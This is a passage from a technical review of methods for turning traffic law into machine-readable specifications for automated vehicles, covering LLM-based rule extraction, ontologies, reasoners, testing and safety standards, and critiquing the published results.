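They therefore describe laws and scenes with the same 227 tags. The tags form a tree with six branches (road, infrastructure, traffic management, environment, objects and digital information), much like the six-layer model. A tag is a path through this tree, such as /Road/Intersection/T-intersection. Jian and colleagues split four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each for one kind of scenario.

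Let K be the tags that make up a provision's conditions, and let Q be the tags of the scene, together with all the more general tags above them in the tree. The program retrieves the provision if

```
K ⊆ Q
```

which means that every tag of the provision is also a tag of the scene. Suppose a car in a town approaches a pedestrian crossing at a T-junction, and a pedestrian is there. With invented tags in the style of the paper, Q has nine members:

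```
from the scene:      /Road/Urban
                     /Road/Intersection/T-intersection
                     /Infrastructure/Marking/Crosswalk
                     /Objects/Pedestrian

added from above:    /Road
                     /Road/Intersection
                     /Infrastructure
                     /Infrastructure/Marking
                     /Objects
```

The table applies the condition to three provisions, also invented.

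| Provision | K | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|
| Give way to pedestrians at a crossing | Crosswalk, Pedestrian | Yes |
| Slow down before an intersection | Intersection | Yes, because the program added the more general tag |
| Drive at walking pace at a crossing in fog | Crosswalk, Fog | No, because Fog is not in Q |

A surplus tag in K can make the car miss a duty. For example, if the model wrongly adds "traffic light" to the first provision, the program no longer retrieves the duty to give way at crossings without lights. Leaving out a tag usually makes the car too cautious, because the program then retrieves duties that don't apply. Without the tag "pedestrian", it retrieves the duty to give way even at an empty crossing.

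The condition also treats missing information as a "no". If the camera misses the pedestrian, the tag is not in Q and the duty is left out, an error that the open-world assumption is meant to prevent. A provision that applies only where there are no traffic lights would need a tag for their absence.

### How well the model assigns tags

Jian and colleagues tagged the 310 provisions by hand and used the tags to train and test Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model answers yes or no for every pair of provision and tag, about 70,000 questions in all. Their own method leaves the model unchanged but adds 20 artificial "words" to each question, which are strings of numbers learned separately for each tag.

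In the table, recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found, precision is the share of the model's tags that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model retrained on tagged provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model with passages from a standard on scenario categories | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
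| Model with a written definition of each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Model with learned "words" for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The model alone found almost all the right tags, but about four in five of the tags it assigned were wrong. It often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" to a provision that only mentioned traffic lights. Surplus tags like these are the dangerous kind of error, and even with the best method, about a quarter of the assigned tags were wrong.

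The written definitions did only slightly worse than the learned "words", which are numbers that nobody can read. The definitions make each question much longer (788 tokens instead of 45), but a lawyer can read and correct them. For a specification that people have to defend later, that seems worth the small loss.

### From provisions to duties

Once the program has retrieved the provisions, the same model sorts them into what the driver must and must not do, based on phrases such as "should" and "not allowed". It then extracts the behaviour from each provision. Jian and colleagues tested this on OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios. The scenarios contain only 896 different combinations of tags, so the team could write out the correct requirements for each combination by hand.

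Jian and colleagues compared the model's text with their own by counting shared words. The F1 score was 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, about twice the best scores of the other methods (0.364 and 0.390). They describe the improvements as "relative gains" of 36.9% and 38.2%, but these figures are differences in percentage points.

Shared words are a weak measure of legal correctness. "Vehicles give way to pedestrians" and "pedestrians give way to vehicles" contain the same words, so one would get a perfect word-overlap score as a translation of the other. Scores for pairs of neighbouring words, which depend on word order, were lower (0.592 and 0.675). It is impossible to tell from any of these scores how many of the 896 combinations had a missing or wrong duty. It is also unclear from the main text whether the retrieval used the hand-made tags or the model's.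 If it used the hand-made tags, the scores don't include the model's tagging errors.

A field test at a national competition in China provides better evidence. Jian and colleagues used their rules to monitor 20 automated driving systems on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield to road users with priority, such as pedestrians at a marked crossing, and 85 per cent crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate. The team had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not represent ordinary driving.

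### From a court ruling to Prolog

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had a language model write executable rules instead of a prose list of duties. The rules were in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. They gave the model 20 rules that German courts had inferred from sign 295, the solid white line. One forbids drivers to cross the line to overtake a vehicle that has stopped to turn left, which is relevant to a developer who wants the car to cross a solid line around an obstacle.

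The table shows the four stages for another rule, which forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line.

| Stage | What the model produces | In the example | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Roles | Who does what, how, under which conditions and exceptions, and which facts the rule takes for granted | A driver overtakes by using the oncoming lane; this is a prohibition | Is anything missing, and is each unstated fact true? |
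| 2. Scene | A short description of the traffic | A slower vehicle is ahead, and the line separates two opposing lanes | Is this the kind of road the court meant? |
| 3. Logic | A Prolog rule and a short explanation | Overtaking is prohibited if it uses the oncoming lane across the line | Do the conditions match the first two stages? |
| 4. Output | All of this in a fixed format | The original sentence, roles, scene, code and explanation | Do the parts agree? |

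All four stages are in one prompt, so a lawyer cannot correct the roles before the model writes the code. Splitting the prompt would be easy and would let the lawyer do so.

The unstated facts are probably the most useful part for a lawyer. In the example, the model listed as a fact that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic, which is often false. Other rules in the same set concern solid lines between two lanes in the same direction, or at the edge of the carriageway, where drivers may cross them. The mistake is harmless here because the Prolog rule separately requires an oncoming lane, but a lawyer could spot it in the plain English list without knowing any Prolog.

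Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and experts assessed whether each translation ran and was faithful to the rule. With the four stages, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. It translated 12 correctly with an ordinary prompt containing 19 worked examples, and 11 with the same kind of prompt when the rules were rewritten in restricted English. The four stages corrected four rules that the ordinary prompt got wrong but failed on one that it got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

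The errors are more informative than the totals:

- The ordinary prompt turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left into a lane for both at once.
- All three methods failed on a rule that drivers must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model did not connect the narrow lane with the ban.
- All three also failed on a rule about what a pedestrian may trust, namely that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. This rule doesn't tell a driver to do anything.
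- Vague terms stayed vague. The model wrote a condition called safe_distance without saying how far that is.
- Rules like "stop until the light turns green" tended to become bans with no end.

Stronger models have appeared since, so the error rate of one in four is probably out of date. A better model would still have no authority to decide what distance counts as "safe". The task was also easier than extracting rules from legal texts, because the model received each ruling already condensed into a single English sentence. Condensing a judgment of many pages into that sentence may well be the harder part.

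The same difficulty arises outside traffic law. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, Zin, Wehnert and colleagues (2026) found recurring errors of structure and meaning in translations of Article 6 of the EU's data protection regulation, and they consider expert validation essential.

### Language models that write the ontology

In a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (NLL2FR 2025), Galileo Sartor and colleagues came closer to the Braunschweig method by having language models write OWL. They gave each model one finished example, Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, which requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. The model then had to write classes for other rules, with one subclass for vehicles that comply with the rule and another for those that violate it.

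Rule 175 requires drivers to stop behind the white line unless the light is green. In shorter notation, one of Meta's Llama models defined compliance like this:

```
VehicleAtStopLineR175Compliant  ≡
    (mustStopBehindStopLine = true)  ⊓  (lightIsNotGreen = true)
```

Judging by its name, the first property represents the duty to stop, not the act of stopping. A car that runs a red light still has that duty, so the reasoner would classify it as compliant. Someone would notice this error only by testing the reasoner on a car that runs a red light. Sartor and colleagues include such test vehicles in their procedure when available, but report no error rates.

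The same rule caused a different problem in related work. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, used Llama 3.3 to translate the Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted English that a program converts to Prolog. The result for Rule 175 was, in substance:

```
ego must stop behind the line
    if the light is not green
ego can go on
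    if the light is amber
    and ego has crossed the line or is too close to stop safely
```

In the translation, a car at an amber light that is too close to stop safely has to stop, because amber is not green, but is also allowed to go on. The Highway Code makes this permission an exception to the requirement to stop, but the translation doesn't connect the two.

Three reviewers with experience in logic programming assessed translations of four rules. By majority, they judged three faithful to the source, including a translation of Rule 175, but only one syntactically correct. Automatic correction did not help much. The syntax checker rejected "give way to traffic on the main road" because the phrase didn't fit any template, so the model changed "on" to "at".

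### Tests derived from traffic rules

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses extracted rules to test driving software. It changes a recorded street scene and checks whether the software's behaviour changes as it should. This method, called metamorphic testing, is convenient because the tester need not know the correct speed, only that it should fall when, for example, a pedestrian appears.

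An ontology limits what the language models can write. Each test consists of a type of road, a change to the scene (to infrastructure, objects or the environment) and an expected behaviour. From the rule that drivers must stop at a steady red light, the program derived:

```
Given  the car approaches an intersection
When   the program adds a red light at the roadside
Then   the car should slow down
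```

The rule requires the car to stop at the red light, but the published list of behaviours contains only slowing down, turning left, turning right and keeping the current motion. Software that slows down and then runs the light could therefore pass this test. In one such case, the software did slow down, and reviewers objected that the car should have stopped completely. Salem and colleagues' list includes "stop" but not "slow down".

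Liang and colleagues selected 38 German and 72 Californian rules by hand from official rulebooks. Three language models each proposed tests, and GPT-4o chose among the proposals using three yes-or-no questions. Three experts in metamorphic testing then rated the chosen tests. In 93.3 per cent of ratings for Germany and 94.4 per cent for California, they agreed that the test matched the rule. According to the paper, the experts reviewed every rule, but the percentages fit 90 ratings per region, which would cover only 30 rules per region.

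The ontology probably helped with the next step, in which image-editing software changes the scene. Without the ontology, GPT-4o described settings in too much detail, such as a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides, and the editing often failed. Only 31.5 per cent of test cases were valid in Germany and 19.6 per cent in California, compared with 40.7 and 47.9 per cent for the full system. The full system also used more models and a way of matching rules to scenes, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the ontology.

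The verdict of a valid test can still be doubtful. Liang and colleagues showed 118 cases to 15 licensed drivers, and the drivers' judgement of the car's behaviour matched the program's in 66.2 per cent of cases.

### A driving model trained on the Highway Code

Formal rules can also shape the driving software itself. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that controls a simulated car from camera images. They analysed the Highway Code by hand, so no language model extracted the rules. The result was three checks, for safe speed (Rule 125), following distance (Rule 126) and priority for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users (Rules H1 and H2). The second is:

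```
required distance = normal stopping distance
                    × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle)
```

Each factor in brackets increases the distance in bad conditions, but only the largest one applies. If a wet road doubled the distance and fog tripled it, the car would need three times the normal distance, not six. Dagda and colleagues call such equations their numerical interpretation of the Code.

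The driving model first learned to imitate about 20,000 simulated examples. It then received a reward for passing the checks and a penalty for departing from the example. On about 3,600 new images, the best version passed 97.6 per cent of the checks, up from 92.9 per cent after imitation alone.

The model behind the earlier figure had failed the priority check every time it applied, including whenever a pedestrian was at a crossing. Its average still looked respectable because it did well on the other checks. After the second stage of training, Dagda and colleagues observed no more failures on the priority check. The score for following distance rose only from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

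The same checks served as both the training reward and the test score, so the result shows that the model learned to pass them, not necessarily that it drives lawfully. The priority check requires only that the car begin the necessary braking, so a car could pass it and still not stop. A separate vision model supplied the facts about each scene in both training and testing. If it missed a pedestrian, the priority check did not apply and no violation was counted. The paper describes the simulated weather as clear or rainy but reports results for icy roads, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet.

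### What remains of the link to the law

| Study | Link to the source | Record of the interpretation | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | The program retrieves the provision, but the final output is two lists of behaviours | Tags, assigned with learned numbers that nobody can read | The team's own answers; experts in the field test |
| Zin and colleagues | The sentence, without the court decision it came from | Unstated facts, scene and explanation in plain English | Experts, number not given |
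| Sartor and colleagues | Rule number in the class names | Subject, action and conditions, without reasons | The team, by comparison with a hand-made ontology |
| Dal Pont and colleagues | The original text, which goes back to the model with each syntax error | The model's step-by-step reasoning | Three people with experience in logic programming |
| Liang and colleagues | None among the listed database fields | None beyond the test itself | Three testing experts; 15 drivers for the verdicts |
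| Dagda and colleagues | Rule number for each check | Equations | The checks themselves |

Keeping the link to the provision would be easy. Liang and colleagues' database already has a field for how often the program has used each test, and adding one for the traffic rule would take no more effort. Jian and colleagues' program processes the provisions one at a time, so it could attach each provision's number to the behaviour it extracts. In Dagda and colleagues' work, only the checks are linked to provisions. The trained model outputs throttle and steering, and it is no easier than before to find out why it brakes.

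*An Ontology-Guided Multi-Anchor Graph Retrieval Framework for Traffic Legal Liability Determination* (2026) describes a stricter setup for a program that answers liability questions. The language model must quote phrases from the statute word for word, and it may cite only the provisions (at most eight) that the program has retrieved. A simple text search can then expose an invented quotation, but it cannot establish that a genuine one supports the answer.

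The interpretation is harder to preserve. A language model will give a reason for each rule, but Dal Pont and colleagues' reviewers found the reasoning correct for all four rules and only one of the finished translations free of syntax errors. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that the rule is right. A lawyer could take responsibility for a model's draft, as a lawyer does for the legal opinion in Salem and colleagues' method, by checking and correcting the unstated facts. However, none of these papers reports that a lawyer judged the output.

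This would probably be quicker than starting from nothing, at least for simple provisions. The studies measure how often the models were right, but not how long an expert needs to find and fix the mistakes. For Rule 175, a lawyer would have to notice that one property describes a duty instead of an action, which might take longer than writing the rule.

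## Does the approach scale, and how are its errors found?

Somebody has to find the mistakes in a rule, whether a lawyer or a language model drafted it, but a specification for a whole city would contain too many rules and scenes for one person to read. Engineers divide the search for mistakes into verification and validation. In the method of Salem and colleagues, a reasoner verifies the specification by automatically checking it for contradictions, the only kind of mistake this step finds. Experts validate the specification by judging the behaviour derived from it.

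### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a developer writes two rules for traffic lights and states in the T-Box that no car can perform both maneuvers at once:

```
the light is green  -> keep the lane and stop
the light is red    -> keep the lane and follow the desired speed
```

The developer has mixed up the colours, so the car will stop at green lights and drive through red ones. The reasoner reports no contradiction, because it treats "red" and "green" only as names, and swapping two names throughout a consistent ontology leaves it consistent. The rules also omit amber, and the reasoner doesn't report that either. The rules that let the car hit the pedestrian in scenario B were also consistent.

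Even a conflict between two rules can go undetected, because a rule derives nothing until a scene meets its conditions. For example, the rules for a solid line and for an obstacle in the lane produce a contradiction only once somebody enters a scene with both. Salem and colleagues therefore claim consistency only for the scenarios they considered. The four rules they print for the pedestrian crossing could not have failed the consistency check by themselves, because they only set facts and maneuvers to "true". Stopping and driving on could both be "true" unless the developers had also stated that one excludes the other.

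Salem and colleagues argue that to show the specified behaviour is correct, developers would also have to show that the specification is complete. They can't prove completeness by logic, because the road may always contain something that nobody has modelled. Experts therefore have to judge whether the ontology describes the surroundings well enough, whether the traffic regulation is a sufficient source, and whether the developers settled conflicts between sources sensibly. Experts also have to judge whether the list of scenarios is long enough, and nobody has yet shown how to prove that for any list. Salem and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the remaining risk but not eliminate it.

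A reasoner can check completeness in one limited sense. Westhofen and colleagues ask whether a set of scenario classes covers every scenario. With left and right turns as the classes, the question is whether the T-Box implies

```
Scenario ⊑ Left_Turn_Scenario ⊔ Right_Turn_Scenario
```

where ⊔ stands for everything that belongs to at least one of the two classes. It shouldn't, since a car can also go straight on. A developer might then add a third class and a statement that every scenario belongs to one of the three. The reasoner would now confirm that the list is complete, although the developer has forgotten U-turns.

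### Three minutes of traffic in Aachen

Westhofen and colleagues ran the largest test of a traffic ontology described so far, using A.U.T.O., their ontology of urban traffic. They tested it on inD, a collection of drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four junctions in Aachen. They had formalised 16 of the roughly 300 criticality phenomena, or risk factors, in a catalogue for the reasoner to find.

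Some factors were too vague to define exactly, so they chose definitions that err in a known direction. Their definition of "misconduct" includes only cyclists who wrongly claim priority on a pedestrian crossing and vehicles without lights at night, so it misses most misconduct but should rarely give a false alarm. Their definition of vulnerable road users with access to the road errs the other way, because it includes every pedestrian or cyclist within 4 metres of a traffic lane, even somebody behind a fence. The developer of a behaviour specification could treat "near the crossing" in the same way. A generous definition would make the car stop too often and a strict one too rarely, and a reviewer could see from the record which the developer had chosen.

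The main test used 16 scenarios, four from each junction, lasting about 180 seconds in total. At one scene per second, this gave 183 scenes with 361 road users. The reasoner inferred 114,922 risk factors, or 628 per scene.

Westhofen and colleagues convert this into roughly 1.74 factors per scene and road user. Their own table, which breaks the factors down by type and junction, gives totals of between 17 and 50 per scene and road user. The two results clash because the smaller one comes from dividing by everybody in all 16 scenarios, although these people were never in the same scene:

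```
628 / 361          =  1.74   (road users in all scenarios together)
628 / (361 / 16)   ≈  28     (average number of road users in one scenario)
```

The second figure fits the table. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because some road users leave before their scenario ends and others arrive late.

Most of these factors are pieces of traffic infrastructure hidden from view, such as lane markings. At the third junction they account for 48 of the 50 factors per road user. Without them, 2.5 to 4.2 factors per road user remain, depending on the junction. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that, given the high numbers, the definitions may not be specific enough. Any parked car hides some lane marking from somebody, and a factor that is nearly always present can't be used to distinguish a dangerous scene from a harmless one.

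The reasoner also missed hard braking that a person would have noticed. In one recording, a car approaches a junction while parked vehicles hide a pedestrian, and the driver has to brake hard when the pedestrian appears. The reasoner found that the car and the pedestrian were out of each other's sight, that the car was passing parked vehicles and that the distance became small. It did not report strong braking because the car braked just below the threshold for motor vehicles, 4.61 m/s². A lower threshold would have the same problem with cars that braked just below it. A score for how hard the car braked, like the scores in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, would avoid this, but OWL classes have no degrees of membership.

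It is hard to tell from this test how often the reasoner is right. Westhofen and colleagues count its inferences but don't compare them with the judgement of people who watched the recordings, so there is no rate of false alarms or missed dangers.

They looked for a statistical link between occlusions and crossing paths. Only eight pairs of a car and a pedestrian had paths that were about to cross, and seven of these pairs also had an occlusion. But so did 846 of the other 1,378 pairs, or 61 per cent. The correlation was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it would have been about half that if one of the seven pairs had had a clear view. They also expected paths to cross more often after an occlusion than before it, but the figure they give is for small distances, not crossing paths. Small distances began an average of 0.87 seconds after occlusions, with a standard deviation of 5.83 seconds,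 so the order varied widely.

### Would anyone notice a missing risk factor?

Westhofen and colleagues argue that the catalogue of risk factors could become complete. They assume that the number of factors is finite and that each leaves traces in recorded traffic. An analyst finds near misses with an independent measure, such as the time left before a collision, and checks whether a known factor explains each one. If none does, the analyst has discovered a new factor and adds it to the catalogue. As the catalogue grows, unexplained near misses should become rarer.

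This procedure is sensible and gives developers a number to track. But a fall in that number mainly shows that the catalogue covers common dangers. A danger that occurs once in ten million kilometres could be missing from the catalogue for years without affecting the number.

A more immediate problem is that an average scene in the Aachen results contains 628 factors, so almost every near miss will coincide with a known factor and the analyst will hardly ever classify one as unexplained. In one recorded near miss between two vehicles, the reasoner reported an occlusion before the time to collision fell to 0.6 seconds. Occlusions are so common that one might well have come before an uneventful encounter too, so this one may not explain the near miss. The argument needs factors defined narrowly enough that the presence of one makes a near miss noticeably more likely.

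### Why long recordings are hard to reason about

Because A.U.T.O. has a separate individual for each object in each scene, the number of individuals grows with the length of the recording. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a busy junction with 80 road users and other movable objects and 200 parts of the road and its surroundings, recorded three times a second for half a minute:

```
280 objects × 3 scenes per second × 30 seconds = 25,200 individuals
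```

The paper prints "over 2.5·10^5", which is ten times too many. The mistake also affects the number of possible relations, which depends on the square or the cube of the number of individuals. A relation such as "is behind" could hold between any two individuals, and one such as "hides something from someone" between any three.

| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 6.25·10^10 | 1.56·10^16 |
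| With 25,200 individuals | 6.4·10^8 | 1.6·10^13 |
| With 25,200 individuals, one scene at a time | 7.1·10^6 | 2.0·10^9 |

The corrected figures are still far too large for a reasoner to go through every combination. The last row shows why separating the scenes helps. Most pairs combine things from different moments, such as a lane in the first scene and a car in the fortieth, and the distance between them is irrelevant.

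However, a rule about a cyclist who rides from the pavement onto a crossing needs two scenes. Westhofen and colleagues therefore use a method they call temporal slicing:

1. The reasoner derives everything it can from each scene separately.
2. The program merges the scenes and keeps only one copy of things that don't change, such as lanes.
3. It works out from the T-Box which classes and relations have a connection with time, and removes all other individuals.
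4. The reasoner derives what follows from the remaining individuals over the whole scenario.
5. The program puts the removed individuals back.

For example, if no rule about time depends on street lamps, the lamps are used only in the first step. How much this saves depends on the ontology, because a class may be connected to a rule about time indirectly, through a chain of definitions in which each shares a name with the next. In an ontology with many internal links, such chains could reach nearly every class, and the program would have little to remove.

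Westhofen and colleagues describe the reduced A-Box as considerably smaller but give no sizes. In the test with 16 scenarios, they left out all factors that depend on more than one scene, because there was too much data. The evidence for slicing is therefore limited to short examples, such as the 6.6-second recording of the hidden pedestrian.

Their reasoner, Pellet, needed a lot of memory and time to process the recordings, and many other reasoners no longer had maintainers in 2022. The lack of maintenance would worry a manufacturer that wanted to base a safety argument on a reasoner, since cars stay on the road for many years.

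### Asking about time instead of reasoning about it

Two of the same researchers later moved time out of the ontology. *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate set of data for each moment and applies the same ontology to every set. Only the query refers to time, using operators like those of temporal logic.

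In their example, the data for the first moment record a human, h, driving a vehicle, and the data for the second moment are empty. Under the ontology, a driver is never a pedestrian. If a tester asks who is not a pedestrian during at least one moment, the answer is h, but if the tester asks who is not a pedestrian at either moment, there is no answer, because h may have got out of the vehicle in the meantime.

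This is useful for another of their example requirements, that the car should adapt its speed in situations where the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed. A tester can search a recorded drive for the moments when the data guarantee that no pedestrians are present, and check the speed at all other moments. A van that hides the pavement then counts as a reason to slow down without a special rule for vans.

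Even for a fairly basic description logic, the time needed to answer a query may grow exponentially in the worst case. One difficulty is statements containing "or". Suppose the ontology includes the rule that every human is a driver or a pedestrian, and the data include only the fact that Jon is a human. The reasoner can confirm that Jon is one or the other, but it can't determine which. It therefore has to consider both possibilities together instead of checking each one separately and combining the results.

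Westhofen, Jung and Neider (2025), in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*, reduce this work by splitting a query into a part about the present and a part about the rest of the recording:

```
A until B  =  B now,
              or A now and, from the next moment on, A until B
```

The program then needs the slow joint check only for alternatives that concern the same moment. Westhofen and colleagues found that it was faster than the 2024 tool on every benchmark, sometimes by a factor of about a hundred. The worst case is still exponential, but they identified a class of queries that never need the joint check, so a tester can word queries to avoid it.

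### The nine requirements

Salem and colleagues avoid long recordings by writing every rule for a single scene. They separately assess whether their method would work in a full-sized project by judging it against nine requirements they had derived from earlier research.

| | A behaviour specification should | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | come explicitly from the needs of the people concerned | met |
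| 2 | adapt to changes in those needs and to technical limits | not tested |
| 3 | be consistent in all the scenarios considered | met |
| 4 | use a consistent description of the surroundings | met |
| 5 | contain only information that affects the required behaviour | met |
| 6 | help to identify the capabilities the vehicle needs | not covered |
| 7 | be independent of the technical solution | met |
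| 8 | provide criteria for judging several maneuver options | partly shown |
| 9 | support several levels of detail | partly shown |

The five requirements that Salem and colleagues count as met concern how they built the specification, and most would hold for any careful use of the method. The first is more doubtful in practice, because the example rests on one section of the traffic regulation and its guideline. They say that a purely regulatory perspective leaves out some relevant needs. Passengers, for instance, were not consulted for the example.

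Their argument for the fifth requirement also seems too weak. They point out that a rule applies only if the scene contains the things it mentions. This prevents a rule about tram stops from affecting a street without trams, but it doesn't show that everything in the specification is necessary. A developer could test this by removing each fact in turn and seeing whether the derived maneuver changes in any scenario.

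The second requirement matters most for a company that has to maintain a specification for years. Salem and colleagues changed a rule after the car hit the pedestrian, but they don't count this as a test of adaptability. A proper test could start from a real amendment to the traffic regulation. The developers would count the rules they had to change and check whether the car's behaviour had changed anywhere it shouldn't. The repaired pedestrian rule would have done badly on that check, because it made the car stop for people who didn't want to cross.

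The sixth requirement is to derive the capabilities a car needs from the behaviour specified for it. For example, if the car has to stop for a pedestrian beside a zebra crossing, it must be able to detect people there from far enough away. Salem and colleagues leave this to future work and mention promising aviation research that uses ontologies to connect a mission's tasks with the capabilities they require.

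For the eighth requirement, they showed that people can use the specification to recognise a bad maneuver. They did not measure how bad a maneuver is, which developers would need to know to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the ninth, they derived behaviour only from functional scenarios, which contain no numbers.

### Entering the scenes by hand

Developers enter each scene in the A-Box by hand, and Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoner can't detect mistakes in this step. If a developer enters the stripes one cell ahead of the car instead of two, the printed rule that captures the stripes no longer applies, so the reasoner doesn't infer a valid crossing, an intention to cross or a stop. This produces no contradiction, so a reviewer may spend an hour checking the rules before looking at the scene.

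An ordinary program could catch some of these mistakes, for example by warning the developer if a scene has a blue crossing sign but no stripes in the expected cell. A reasoner won't give this warning, because of the open-world assumption.

Salem and colleagues suggest generating the A-Box from stiEF, a scenario description language that developers would find easier and that already works with industry tools. This would save typing and prevent some mistakes, though a developer could still describe the wrong scene. Bagschik and colleagues' motorway generator created its scenes without any manual entry.

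Somebody would still have to check the results. If an expert needed ten minutes to judge the derived maneuver in each of that generator's 1,016 scenes, checking a single road layout in good weather would take more than four working weeks. The reasoner also derives everything that follows from the rules, including redundant statements that the developer has to sort out by hand. The 628 risk factors per scene in Aachen are an extreme case of the same problem.

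Salem and colleagues reply that all model-based engineering takes effort, and that only a comparison in a real project could show whether their method takes more. This is reasonable, but it leaves the amount of effort unknown. Reporting the hours spent on the two scenarios at the pedestrian crossing would have been a useful start.

Developers could reduce the work by writing rules that each apply to many scenarios. Salem and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generality and traceability. Assumptions are easy to find when each scenario has its own analysis, but there are too many analyses to complete. A rule that covers a hundred scenarios may rest on assumptions that hold in only 95 of them, and developers then have to find the other five. Salem and colleagues leave open how much developers can infer about the rest of the operational domain from a fault found in one scenario.

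### Finding mistakes after the cars are on the road

No check during development can prove that a specification is complete, so Salem and colleagues recommend monitoring the vehicles for as long as they are in use. They argue that written assumptions make monitoring easier because engineers know what to look for. If the specification assumes that anyone near a crossing wants to use it, engineers can search the recordings for people who stood near one and never crossed.

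A query language like that of Westhofen and colleagues complicates this search, because the query returns a person only if the data rule out the person crossing at any moment. If the recording has a two-second gap, that person is no longer a certain answer. The engineers could add a statement that nobody can be on the pavement and on the crossing at the same time, but they would still need data that place the person on the pavement throughout.

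The approach may also have to search far more data than the three minutes in the Aachen test. Westhofen and colleagues mention that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had accumulated 7.14 million miles of driving data by December 2023. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is more than 350,000 hours. Manufacturers would select critical moments first, but this selection again depends on somebody's idea of what is critical.

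The ontology could also run in the vehicle to check sensor data against the developers' assumptions. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian moving at 40 km/h. If the T-Box sets a lower maximum speed for pedestrians, the reasoner reports a contradiction. The sensors may have measured the speed wrongly, the software may have mistaken someone on an electric scooter for a pedestrian, or the assumption may be false. The car could respond cautiously in all three cases and save the recording for an engineer. Westhofen and colleagues did not test this use, and they say nobody has yet examined whether their method works in real time or with incomplete sensor data.

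Monitoring can reveal a problem long before anyone knows its cause. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether a software update fixed a defect in Waymo's vehicles. The defect could make them pass school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms after initially slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026.

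The regulator has not yet determined the causes, so the case is not evidence of a faulty specification. The vehicles may have had the right rule but failed to detect the lights, or detected them and planned badly. With a traceable specification, an investigator could first check whether any rule required the vehicles to keep waiting until the lights stopped flashing. If such a rule existed and applied in the recorded scene, the investigator could then examine the sensors and planning software. If no such rule existed, the investigator could find out which traffic law the developers had used and how they had interpreted it.

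## What do safety standards and vehicle law ask of such a specification?

European vehicle law requires manufacturers to build automated vehicles that obey traffic rules and to explain their safety measures to an approval authority. Under safety standards, requirements should also be traceable. An investigator can trace a car's behaviour back to a traffic law only if the manufacturer kept a record. Neither the law nor the standards prescribe a form for the behaviour specification, so a manufacturer may use ontologies, spreadsheets or prose.

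### What the standards recommend

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but manufacturers still can't ignore them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) notes that product laws typically call for development to match the state of the art, which can include standards, research and industry practice.

ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring a behaviour specification. Salem and colleagues read it as requiring developers to look for gaps and errors in the specified behaviour that could cause unreasonable risk, and to keep their requirements traceable. Developers also need a set of requirements for the whole vehicle, which can include its intended behaviour. The standard gives no guidance on how to write these requirements. A table of prose descriptions with a column for assumptions might satisfy it as well as an ontology would.

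ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed. A developer could take the class names for an operational domain ontology from the standard. It can be used to record fog as a condition, but it does not specify whether the car should slow down in fog or stay in the depot.

The IEEE 2846 standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users. According to Salem and colleagues, these assumptions cover only how others move, and regulators or manufacturers have to refine them. They help a developer judge how quickly a pedestrian could step off the kerb, but not whether the pedestrian wants to cross.

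ISO/TR 4804, an advisory technical report, notes that some traffic rules, such as the meaning of a stop sign, apply directly in many settings, while others need interpretation. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* also provides guidance, and exempts systems that were already in use or in development when it was published.

Nolte and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how a behaviour specification could link several standards. A car follows its lane too fast past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out between two of them. In ISO 21448's terms, the specification is insufficient because it omits hidden areas. The developers add them, then derive from the revised specification a requirement that the camera software's training images contain labelled hidden areas. That second step falls under ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence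 in road vehicles. The Braunschweig team encountered the same gap in its 2022 trial, when a parked car hid the pedestrians.

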